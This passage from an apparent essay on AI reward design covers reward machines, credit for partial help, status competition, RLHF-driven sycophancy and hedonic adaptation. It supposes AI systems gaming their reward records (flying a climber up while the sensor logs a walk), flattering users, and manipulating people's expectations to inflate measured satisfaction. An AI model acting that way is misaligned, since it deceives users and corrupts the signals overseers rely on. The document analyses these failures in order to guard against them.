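The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of what has happened. Abel and colleagues set this aside partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible histories after ten steps, and a system would never see most of them.

A reward machine keeps only as much of the history as the task requires. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of stages with rules for moving from one to another when certain events occur. In one example, an agent delivers coffee in an office, and its reward for reaching the office depends on what it did before. In the initial stage, reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves the reward machine to another stage, in which reaching the office earns 1 point. If the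 agent steps on a decoration and breaks it, the episode ends with no reward.

The climber's case needs only two stages, "on foot so far" and "has had a lift". Boarding any vehicle on the way up switches the stage from the first to the second. The reward for reaching the top is 10 in the first stage and 2 in the second, and the deductions for effort and fares are unchanged. Climbing is now worth 10 − 6 = 4 and flying 2 − 1 = 1, as they should be. A system that knows both the climber's position and the stage can use ordinary learning methods, because the reward again depends only on the current state, which now includes the stage.

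This approach stops working when no finite number of stages is enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how many times an agent has reached a state. A reward machine can check whether a player has placed at least fifty blocks of a hundred-block house, or even track the exact number with 101 stages. But it can't check whether the player has placed more blocks than the assistant in a building of unlimited size, because the lead it must track can grow without end. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) solves this by adding counters. According to *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two counters are enough to compute anything a computer can, but they can make learning much slower. That paper proposes a stack, which is a simpler kind of extra memory. The limit hardly matters for most earned goods, since few people care whether they did 61 or 62 per cent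 of something.

A designer could also use temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, to write a formula such as "the climber never boards a vehicle before reaching the top". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists temporal logic among the alternatives to ordinary rewards. The formula is either true or false of a given ascent, so a policy's score is its chance of making the formula true. This suits someone for whom only an unaided climb counts, but it gives no partial credit.

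Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, proves, under certain assumptions about consistent choice, how little memory of the past is enough to represent a person's preferences. Two histories can be stored as one if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after any further step. For a climber who cares about reaching the summit on foot but not about which path they took, the north and south paths can be stored as one history, but a helicopter ride must be stored separately. The proof takes the person's preferences as given, so a designer can use it to decide what to store only after learning what the person cares about.

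*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning the stages from behaviour. It looks for the histories that would best separate the candidate reward machines that still fit, and queries what the demonstrator would do after them. One query can eliminate half of the candidates, and if every query did, ten would reduce a thousand candidates to about one. For the climber, the most useful comparison is between choices made an hour below the top after walking there and after flying there, because candidates that ignore the past predict the same choice in both cases.

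### Who did what

All of these methods still leave the problem of recording events correctly. A reward machine changes stage only if something detects that the climber has boarded a vehicle. Researchers have usually assumed that detection is perfect, but Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that any detection errors lead a system to learn the wrong reward machine. If a sensor sometimes labels a cable-car ride as a walk, the system will observe "walks" that the climber did not value, and may conclude that walking has nothing to do with what the climber values.

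The method assigns each event a probability instead of a yes or no, gives more weight to more probable histories, and learns a new reward machine whenever the current one no longer fits its estimate of what has happened. In tests with several levels of noise, it did about as well as systems that used handwritten reward machines, and better than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. This is good evidence that accidental sensor errors are manageable, at least in simulated tasks where a designer has already named the events that matter.

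Recording how a result was reached is harder when the system's reward depends on the record. In the climber's case, arriving on foot earns 8 more points than arriving by air, so a system that maximizes reward would gain 8 points by flying the climber up and getting the sensor to register a walk. It could do this without tampering with the sensor. Similarly, an essay-writing assistant whose reward depends on how many words the student typed could dictate the essay for the student to type. The log would be accurate even though the student had composed none of the essay. This is the same problem as the implanted memory, except that the misleading evidence is in a log file instead of the climber's brain. Designers can make this harder by denying the system access to the log and by checking some cases with the student, who usually knows whether they wrote the essay.

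Even an honest record doesn't settle whose work a result was. Suppose a guide finds the route and a climber who could never have found it makes the ascent. The ascent needed both of them, so a rule that gives full credit to anyone whose contribution was necessary gives full credit to each. A person's share also depends on which parts of the work count. A porter who carries the rucksack may do more physical labour than a guide who pulls the climber up the one hard pitch, but most climbers would mind the guide's help far more. The record therefore has to show which parts a person did, and the person has to say which parts matter.

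### Partial help

So far the climber has received credit only for walking the whole way, but most real help is partial. Let s now stand for the own share, the part of the result that is due to the person's own work and not to help, from 0 for a passenger to 1 for an unaided climber. Being at the top is still worth 2. Suppose effort costs 6s, help costs 1 − s, and the credit for having climbed is 8s², so that someone who does half the work gets a quarter of the credit. The total is

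$$2 + 8s^2 - 6s - (1 - s) = 1 - 5s + 8s^2$$

The total is 1 for a passenger, 0.5 for someone who does half the work and 4 for someone who does it all. Doing half is the worst of the three because the climber makes half the effort but gets little credit for it. The total is lowest, at 0.22, when the climber does 5/16 of the work, or about 31 per cent. The climber has to do more than 62.5 per cent of the work before the ascent is worth more than a flight.

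The advice depends on the shape of the credit curve. With linear credit of 8s, the total becomes 1 + 3s, so each extra tenth of the work adds 0.3, and getting help with half the work scores midway between flying and climbing. With credit of 8√s, someone who does a small part of the work gets most of the credit, and a moderate amount of help is better than none.

| Own share | Credit 8s² | Credit 8s | Credit 8√s | State-based learner's estimate |
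|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.16 | 6.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The squared curve fits feats people want to complete alone, such as a solo ocean crossing, where a tow for part of the way spoils most of the achievement. A helper should then either stay out or, if the person only wants to get across, do the whole thing. The square-root curve fits the gardener with the bad back, who gladly leaves the digging to somebody else. A state-based learner is dangerous at every level of help because, as the last column shows, it rates any additional help as an improvement.

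All three people assign a value of 1 to doing none of the work and 4 to doing all of it. A study that compares only unaided work with complete automation therefore cannot distinguish them, although one wants help and another would hate it. Designers also need to offer intermediate amounts of help. Offering help with half the work would be enough to distinguish these three.

### Reasons as well as rankings

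Each repair so far still represents a person's values by giving each history one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend reward machines and temporal logic for preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, but they doubt that a better score is enough. A person may have no settled view on whether a half-assisted climb is better than a quiet day at home. Giving each a single number implies an answer anyway, so the climber's scores of 2, 8 and −6 don't show where the climber has no settled view.

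Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three steps. First, the person evaluates each option under several separate concepts, such as comfort, beauty or achievement. The person then weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. Finally, the person decides using whatever ranking results. Many of these concepts are what philosophers call thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate a thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention novelty, which depends on how a research paper relates to what the field already knew, so two identical papers can differ in novelty if one appeared ten years earlier. Achievement is similar, because calling something an achievement partly describes how it came about.

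In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them. They argue that this requires "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value and show what justifies it. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they object that preferences leave out people's reasons, which a utility function could record only with "impractically large state spaces". One early method is to interview people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice, and to count as values only the criteria that are not merely a means to something else. The effort of running a marathon could pass that test, unlike the effort of doing an arithmetic exercise.

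They are equally critical of simply writing values down as text, which is how developers now instruct many AI systems. A system told to be helpful and asked for the answers to a take-home exam could give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts and leave the answers to the student. An instruction to respect people's effort would be just as vague, because it doesn't specify which effort to respect.

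For limit-dependent goods, these proposals mainly help a system generalise. If a system has learned only that a climber prefers walking to flying, it has little basis for predicting whether the climber would want a motorised exoskeleton or a drug that removes fatigue. If it has also learned that the climber wants to find out whether they are strong enough, it can predict that both would spoil the climb and that a better map would not. Another climber, who walks up every Sunday to talk to a daughter, might be happy to take a cable car with her.

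A utility function over whole histories can rank results by how they were reached, so a defender of preference models can reply that nothing new is needed and that a reason is just a pattern in the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions over long sequences can capture preferences that extend over time, but they object that such functions are too unconstrained. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one function that fits assigns a high value to apples. Another assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else, which fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person will choose in any other situation.

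The defender can restrict the function, for example by letting it depend only on comfort, own share and company. Edelman and colleagues answer that whoever chooses those features, or decides which of the endless possible comparisons to ask about, is already relying on a theory of what people value. That seems right, but it narrows the disagreement. A preference model with well-chosen features and a thick model of value could recommend the same things, so the two should be compared on how well they predict people's choices when a new kind of help appears. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. People's stated reasons are also fallible, since some of them will be effort justification. Until someone runs that comparison, a designer can build a reward machine with a few stages, ask people why those stages matter to them, and use the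 answers to guess which new events should count as a lift.

A record of how a person reached a result cannot capture some of what they want, because it also depends on what other people do. A climber who wants to be the only club member to have reached the summit on foot loses that when a second member walks up, even though the climber's own history has not changed.

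## How to add up preferences for standing above others

When a second club member walks up the mountain, they gain an ascent and do nothing wrong, but the first climber is no longer the only member to have done it. An assistant that works only for the second climber would count the ascent and ignore the first climber's loss, while one that works only for the first might look for ways to stop other members from climbing the mountain. A system that serves the whole club has to decide how much the first climber's loss matters, if at all.

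In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where output can grow for everyone, from the positional economy, where goods are scarce by nature or social convention, or get worse as more people use them. Crowds spoil a quiet beach, and not everyone can be in the top tenth of earners. Hirsch compared competition for such goods to a crowd at a parade, where nobody sees better if everyone stands on tiptoe.

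*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) summarises a 1985 model by the economist Robert Frank, in which what people get from a positional good depends on their percentile rank in owning it. Someone who buys a bigger car and moves from the 50th percentile to the 60th pushes everyone in between down a little. Buyers don't pay for this harm, which economists call an externality, so people who decide separately spend too much on positional goods and too little on everything else. The public health researcher Sara Solnick gives cosmetic surgery as an example in Harvard Magazine, since people who have it raise the standard for everyone else.

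The harm need not involve envy. Parents pay more for houses near good schools, but however much they all spend, half of the children still go to schools in the bottom half. Parents who don't pay more may feel no resentment, but their children still end up in worse schools.

### How much people care about rank

Solnick and Hemenway surveyed 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health for *Is More Always Better?* (1998). In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Rank mattered most for physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

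In a survey quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, only 33 per cent of people chose rank over a higher income when asked the same question. The share rose to 48 per cent when the choice was between earning $200,000 while others earn $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earn $800,000. This fits Keynes's view that relative needs remain when absolute needs are met. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) offered similar choices to a large German sample in *Revisiting Positional Choice* and found that people cared most about rank for household income and their children's IQ.

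These choices are hypothetical, and the critique *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how a survey is designed and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Friedman's *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference* proposes migration as a test. Someone who moves from a rich society to a poor one usually rises in relative position, yet far more people try to move the other way. But migrants may keep comparing themselves with the people they left behind, in which case moving to a rich country raises both their income and their rank.

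A field experiment avoids the problem of imaginary incomes. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website listing everyone's pay at the university. This doubled the share of employees who used the site, and most of the new users looked up people in their own department. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more than the median became no more satisfied. Some of the dissatisfaction was probably about unfairness rather than rank, since a colleague's higher pay for the same work is also evidence of how the employer treats its staff.

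Imas and Madarász studied a narrower preference, for having what others want and cannot get. They offered people a T-shirt designed for the experiment. In some sessions everyone could buy one, and in others the experimenter publicly barred a few people chosen by a die roll. Among those who could still buy, the median of the most they would pay was $5, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred. The mean rose by nearly half. Because the exclusion was random, it gave buyers no information about the shirt's quality, which people often infer from scarcity.

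In this model, a thing's value to you is how much you like it plus a bonus that depends on how much more somebody else would have enjoyed it. Suppose you value a shirt at $4 before any bonus, and a person who can't have it values it at $6. If your bonus is half the difference, the shirt is worth $5 to you. If the other person values it at only $3, you get no bonus, because you don't enjoy excluding somebody who wants it less than you do.

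An online study with 446 participants tested this, using a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Some participants learned that three others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their average bid was $3.67 when one of the three might be barred from buying and 68 cents higher when all three might be. Participants who learned that the others wanted it no more than they did showed no significant change. In the first group, 51 per cent bid more as exclusion increased, 29 per cent bid the same and 20 per cent bid less, so about half did not show the preference. Everyone was anonymous, so the effect is hard to explain as showing off, but the sums are small.

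### A race between two assistants

Suppose two neighbours have 10 points of welfare each. Either can spend 2 on something that serves only to outdo the other, such as a more impressive car. Being ahead adds 3 points to the leader's welfare, and being behind takes 3 from the other's. If neither spends, they keep 10 each. If one spends, that neighbour has 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 and the other has 10 − 3 = 7. If both spend, neither is ahead and they have 8 each.

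If each neighbour has an AI assistant that serves only its own user, both assistants will recommend spending. Spending gets a user 11 instead of 10 if the other neighbour doesn't spend, and 8 instead of 7 if the other does. Both neighbours therefore spend and end up with 8 each, when they would have had 10 each if neither had spent. Neither assistant has misunderstood its user, so better preference learning would not change the result.

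A fee can stop the race. Suppose each neighbour who spends pays 2.40 into a pool, which the two neighbours divide equally. If only one spends, that neighbour gets 1.20 back and so pays a net 1.20, which goes to the other.

| | No fee | Fee of 2.40, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither spends | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Only the first spends | 11 and 7 | 9.80 and 8.20 |
| Both spend | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |

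Spending is now the worse choice whatever the other neighbour does, since 9.80 is less than 10 and 8 is less than 8.20. Both keep their 10 points and neither pays the fee. The fee deters spending because its net cost to the spender is more than 1, the amount a lone spender would otherwise gain. With two people, who each get half of the fee back, the fee must be above 2. In a large group with the same stakes, where people get almost nothing back, a fee just above 1 would be enough.

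The example assumes that being ahead is as pleasant as being behind is unpleasant, which is not what Card and colleagues found. If the leader instead gains nothing and the other still loses 3, neither neighbour has a reason to spend first, because a lone spender would drop from 10 to 8. But a neighbour who expects the other to spend should also spend, since 8 is better than 7. Both can therefore end up at 8 just because each fears the other will spend. In this version, assistants that could assure each other of their users' intentions would solve the problem without a fee. In the original version, each assistant would have a reason to break that assurance.

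### Counting these preferences in full

A single system that served both neighbours might add up all their preferences, including those about rank. It would compare totals of 20 if neither spends, 18 if one does and 16 if both do, and would advise them to keep their money. Counting every preference in full doesn't start the spending race, and the designer doesn't have to judge which pleasures are respectable. Rank also affects people's lives, because others tend to treat high-status people better.

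But the gains and losses will not always cancel. If a hundred spectators each gain 0.1 from watching someone's humiliation and the victim loses 5, the total is higher when the victim is humiliated. The exclusion experiments raise a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a system can give a free print to each of 100 people and measures its success by how much they would have paid. Barring 40 of them at random raises the total if it makes the other 60 value the print by more than two-thirds more. In the T-shirt experiment, the median doubled, which would be enough if it held for everyone, but the mean rose by nearly half, which would not. A system that counts these preferences in full could therefore have a reason to deny people things it could give them for free, unless the effect was too small.

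Sellers already have such a reason. In another of Imas and Madarász's experiments, the median price that 100 people said they would pay for the print was $4 if all of them could buy it and $6 if only 60, chosen at random, could. A seller would have made more profit by excluding the other 40, as long as each print cost at least $2 to supply.

### Discarding them

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of utilitarianism, thought a moral theory should leave such preferences out. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require helping that person to hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the sum, but still counted the people who have them fully in other respects.

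Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, applies the idea to machines. One line proposes to "zero out" preferences that involve negative altruism, and lists pride and envy there alongside sadism. Putting pride next to sadism looks harsh, but some simple algebra explains it. Let w_A and w_B be the welfare of Alice and Bob apart from any comparison, c how much Alice cares about Bob, and p how much she cares about being ahead of him. Her overall utility is then

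$$U_A = w_A + c\,w_B + p\,(w_A - w_B) = (1+p)\,w_A + (c-p)\,w_B$$

If c is 0.2 and p is 0.3, Alice gains 0.1 for every point that Bob loses. She may not wish him any harm, but a system that maximized her utility would treat his losses as benefits, just as it would for a mild sadist. Setting p to zero makes her utility rise with his welfare again.

Alex Imas suggests in *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* (Chicago Booth Review, 2023) that some people of low standing support anti-immigrant policies partly because they enjoy knowing that others want to come and can't. A system that counted this enjoyment would treat it as a reason for the policies, and the reason would be stronger the more strongly people wanted to immigrate.

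The main objection to discarding these preferences is that this would also exclude legitimate pride. A chess player who wins a national title is proud of having beaten everyone else, and few people would call that malice. On Dunkle's competition account, an achievement is valuable because others would have found it hard, so removing the comparison would remove the achievement. An assistant that gave no weight to winning would also struggle to help anyone prepare for a tournament.

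A designer can usually distinguish pride in doing something well from pleasure in others doing badly. The designer could ask the chess player whether the title would mean as much if the strongest rival had been ill that week. Most serious players would say no, because they want to beat opponents who are playing well. Someone who would be just as happy to win while the rival was ill wants only the rank. In the formula, p should cover only this desire for rank, and the satisfaction of having played well belongs in w_A as an earned good. But many people will have both motives, and those who want only the rank have good reason to deny it.

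Discarding envy can also hide real harm. The underpaid employees in California may have been envious, but they had also learned that they could be earning more. The children in the worse schools lose something even if their parents envy no one. A system that discards the feeling of being behind should therefore still look for other consequences and count them.

### Charging for the harm

A fee like the one in the race lets people seek rank if they want it enough to pay for the damage they cause. The designer doesn't need to decide whether a buyer's motive is pride, envy or a love of large cars. Frank has long argued on these grounds for heavier taxes on luxury spending. Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein object that rich early buyers fund the development of goods that everyone later uses, such as mobile phones. Frank replies that the tax would move spending from consumption to investment, which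 also funds innovation.

An assistant could apply the charge without collecting money, by subtracting the estimated loss to others from each plan's score. Users would then have a reason to switch to an assistant that doesn't subtract anything, and developers would face the same race as the neighbours. A charge on the purchase, or a rule that binds all developers, avoids this.

Setting the amount is harder than the example suggests. If the proceeds went to those who reported the most distress, people would have a reason to exaggerate. Equal shares remove that incentive but leave those who mind most undercompensated. A fee may also make a good more attractive. Imas and Madarász argue that a high price can raise demand for a luxury because it shuts out people who want it and can't afford it. With the net charge of 1.20 in the race, one neighbour would find it worthwhile to spend again if the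 fee raised the value of being ahead from 3 to more than 3.20.

Whether a buyer should pay for a neighbour's hurt feelings is also disputable. Suppose a new kitchen costs 2 and is worth 2.50 to a family that likes cooking and never thinks about status. If seeing it does the neighbour harm worth 3, charging the family for all of that harm would stop the purchase. Most people would think the family should be allowed to buy the kitchen. A charge is easier to defend when the harm is a lost school place or a missed job interview, and when outdoing others is the whole point of the purchase.

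### Encouraging many separate rankings

The remaining approach changes the contests and leaves the preferences alone. The economics article *Polycentric status contests* (2026) models how markets split the worst positional competitions into rival hierarchies. The model predicts that some positional goods disappear and that the most damaging status contests become more useful competitions for prestige. According to the article, governments often prop up a single dominant hierarchy instead.

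A class of thirty shows how much this can help. If the school ranks pupils only by their average mark, one of them comes first. If it holds ten contests, in subjects from chemistry to cooking, and results in one are unrelated to results in another, each pupil's chance of winning at least one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

If abilities in different contests were unrelated, each pupil would have about a 65 per cent chance of finishing in the top three of at least one. Real abilities are related, so the same few pupils would win more often. Still, a system that matched pupils with contests they were likely to enjoy could do far more for them than one that coached all thirty for the same first place. It would also not have to decide whose wish to be first should count.

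However, people also see some contests as more prestigious than others. A pupil who wins the cooking contest in a school that admires only mathematics may get little satisfaction from it, and an AI system cannot make the other pupils care. Some contests can't be split into smaller ones because there is only one prize, such as the only house by a lake or a single vacancy for head surgeon. The optimism about markets comes from a theoretical model, and social media gives a reason to doubt it, because platforms let millions of small communities form but also let everyone compare follower counts.

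A system can use different rules for different effects of rank. It should count lost jobs and school places in full, and support a charge or an agreement where people are racing for them. It should give no weight to a wish that others do worse. It can treat the pride of having beaten good opponents as an earned good and help people find contests where they might feel it. The hardest cases will be those in which no one, including the person, can separate the person's wish to excel from their wish to exclude others.

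### Status when machines make everything else cheap

How a system adds up these preferences will matter more if they become a larger part of what people want. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that they will. When farming became more productive, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on food, and the share of workers on farms fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on most standardized goods. People would then spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where they value a good or service partly because a human made or provided it.

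The essay reports an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was one of a kind than when it was one of many copies, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. Imas thinks this is because people assume a machine could always make another, however few copies the seller promises. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error, so the exact gap is uncertain.

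Other studies find that buyers care less about human origin than they say. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to judge the opening of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. People who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but were willing to pay and work about as much to read the rest as people who saw the human label. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners' preference for AI-generated songs shifted after they learned where the songs came from.

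The strongest evidence against a premium for human work comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*. They ran a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants across three studies. People designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed the others alone. In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Across the studies, telling players who had designed each game barely changed the advantage of AI-designed games, which was 6.8 cents when players didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling players that their money would go to the designer didn't reduce that advantage either.

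The two results may be compatible. Nobody in the game market could own the only copy of anything, so there was no exclusivity for human origin to increase. The human designers also used AI to write the code, and according to Imas, any AI involvement makes a thing seem reproducible. Human origin may therefore matter for a print that someone hangs on a wall but hardly at all for time spent playing a game. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

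It is less certain that spending will shift as Imas expects. In a reply below the essay, the economist Philip Trammell observes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers and craftsmen since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is close to zero. He attributes this to inventors creating new things to buy, which he says AI will speed up. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are closer to Imas. They expect machines to take over whatever people can measure, and see one remaining role for humans in an economy based on "status, human connection, and coordination".

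AI systems should treat status and human connection differently, even though both stay scarce. A nurse has only so many hours, but the nurse's attention is worth no less to one patient when another patient has a good nurse too. If AI takes over the paperwork, nurses can give every patient more attention. A system that treated all human services as positional would miss that opportunity. Treating status as just another service would also be a mistake, because not everyone can have high status at once.

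### Praise that everyone gets

AI systems already supply one scarce good, praise, without limit, which makes it less informative. Suppose half of a writer's drafts are good. If a critic praises 80 per cent of the good drafts and 10 per cent of the weak ones, a praised draft has an 89 per cent chance of being good. If the critic praises every good draft and 90 per cent of the weak ones, that chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance for any draft.

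Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user regardless of the merits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

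Training on such ratings makes the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira and colleagues, analyses mathematically how a slight preference among raters can grow into a large change in behaviour, because training pushes a model towards whatever gets more reward on average. Suppose raters choose the flattering reply over an equally good plain one 60 per cent of the time. In the noisy-choice model, flattery then receives ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more reward. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Under a standard form of this limit, training multiplies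 the odds of flattery by e^(reward gap/β), where β sets how strict the limit is. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that flattered users in 20 per cent of its replies would then do so in about 94 per cent, although four raters in ten had preferred the plain reply.

A rater who rewards a compliment gets a moment's pleasure but makes the model's later compliments to everyone a little less informative, which is also an externality. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it, much like the fee in the race. It is better for the model to praise by a fixed standard, so that when all thirty pupils write well it can tell them all so and be believed. Praise from a supervisor was among the goods for which Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about rank, which might tempt a developer to ration it instead,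 for instance by letting a model praise only the best fifth of essays. Rationing would also make praise informative again, but only by making it positional.

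## How to allow for satisfaction that fades and pleasures that need uncertainty

A writer who gets honest praise from a machine every day will probably enjoy the hundredth compliment less than the first, even if both are equally well earned. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, and it dulls distress as well as pleasure. It can mislead any system that learns from how satisfied people are, because people may stop feeling anything about clean water or a warm house but still have every reason to want them. Other pleasures, such as the suspense of a match or a murder mystery, end as soon as a person learns the outcome. Both kinds of pleasure depend on what a person expects, and a capable system can change those expectations as well as what the person gets.

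### What fades and what lasts

In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell described a "hedonic treadmill". They proposed that good and bad events move people's feelings only briefly before everyone returns to neutral. The best-known evidence is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that ordinary pleasures would seem dull next to the thrill of winning and that the new pleasures money buys would wear off.

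The study doesn't show that we get used to everything, though people often cite it as proof. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from its data that the accident victims were less happy than the controls by about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider a large difference. With only 22 winners, the study could also easily have missed a moderate gain in happiness. And nobody knew how happy any of these people had been before the win or the accident.

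Later research followed the same people for years. In the German surveys that Diener and colleagues review, people who married became happier but, on average, soon adapted. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their lost satisfaction and never quite recovered all of it. People with a certified disability of 100 per cent reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level and adapted very little over about seven years of surveys. Smaller events fit the treadmill idea better. Suh, Diener and Fujita found that good and bad events, many of them fairly ordinary, affected happiness only if they had happened in the past two months.

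Diener and colleagues also correct the idea that everyone returns to neutral. Most people are mildly happy most of the time, and their usual level of happiness depends partly on temperament. That level can change. Over 17 years, 24 per cent of the German sample changed significantly between the first five years and the last five. Life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings can also move in different directions, so a single happiness score may hide what has changed.

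That last point helps explain later evidence on the claim about lotteries. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied the long-run effects of lottery wealth in Sweden, asking people separately how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their lives overall. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that large wins made people more satisfied "but not necessarily happier". A winner may have stopped noticing the new house and still judge, when asked, that life is better than it was.

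The happiness from a wedding or ordinary good luck mostly fades, while serious disability and, to a lesser degree, bereavement go on hurting people for years. Money seems to improve people's judgment of their lives more than their mood. A system that measured only mood would conclude that winning a large sum did people little good, while one that asked them to judge their lives overall would conclude the opposite. Neither system should neglect a disabled person on the assumption that they will get used to the disability.

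### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A simple model shows what goes wrong when a system tries to maximize how satisfied people feel. Let the satisfaction felt in each period be the supply of some good minus the baseline, the level the person has come to expect. After each period, the baseline closes half of the gap:

$$f_t = s_t - b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}f_t$$

Here s is the supply, b the baseline and f the felt satisfaction. Someone who starts with a baseline of 0 and receives a steady supply of 10 feels 10 in the first period, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and almost nothing after ten periods.

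In every period the baseline rises by half of what the person feels, so what the person feels is twice the rise. Adding up all the periods gives

$$\sum_t f_t = 2\,(b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

If the supply is at most 10, the baseline can't rise above 10, so the total can't exceed 20 under any delivery schedule.

| Plan | Felt satisfaction | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 10 from the start | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, … | 20 |
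| Supply 2, 4, 6, 8, then 10 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.88, 1.94, … | 20 |
| Supply 10 until it feels like nothing, withhold it once, then resume | 10, 5, …, 0, −10, 5, 2.5, … | 20 |
| Supply 10 until it feels like nothing, then reset the baseline to 0 | 10, 5, …, 0, 10, 5, 2.5, … | 40 |

Supplying the good gradually spreads the pleasure out but does not add to it. Withholding the good for one period reduces pleasure by 10, and giving it back adds exactly 10. Increasing the supply adds pleasure only while the increase continues. To keep someone's pleasure at 10 in every period, the supply has to rise by 5 each time, reaching 105 by the twentieth period.

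Changing the baseline directly takes far fewer resources. If a system can make a person who has come to expect 10 expect nothing again, it gains another 20 points without supplying anything extra, and it can do this repeatedly. Lowering the baseline to −10, so that the person expects a disaster, gains 40. A shopping assistant does this on a small scale if it says every parcel will take ten days when it knows delivery will take four. Customers who notice will correct for it, so the tactic works best on people who trust the assistant. A system that maximizes felt satisfaction therefore always has an incentive to manipulate expectations, and the incentive gets stronger as there is less room to increase the supply.

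Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot. The first is that adaptation is complete. Suppose the baseline instead offsets only 80 per cent of the effect, as the evidence on disability suggests it sometimes might. A supply of 10 then adds a lasting 2 points per period, plus 16 points in total that fade. Over a hundred periods that comes to 216 points, 200 of them from the lasting part. A system that assumed complete adaptation would ignore nearly all of this benefit.

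The other assumption is that people feel an absence as keenly as a presence. That fits heating in winter, but hardly anyone suffers from having no strawberries in November. If absence feels like nothing, a supply of 10 in every fourth period settles into a pleasure of about 9.3 each time, and the total grows without limit. Eating strawberries every day would yield a total of only 20. Gaps therefore improve treats, but gaps in the water supply would only make people miserable. A system could also gain by withholding treats, so it is safer to let people choose the gaps themselves.

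### Why a learner might do better dissatisfied

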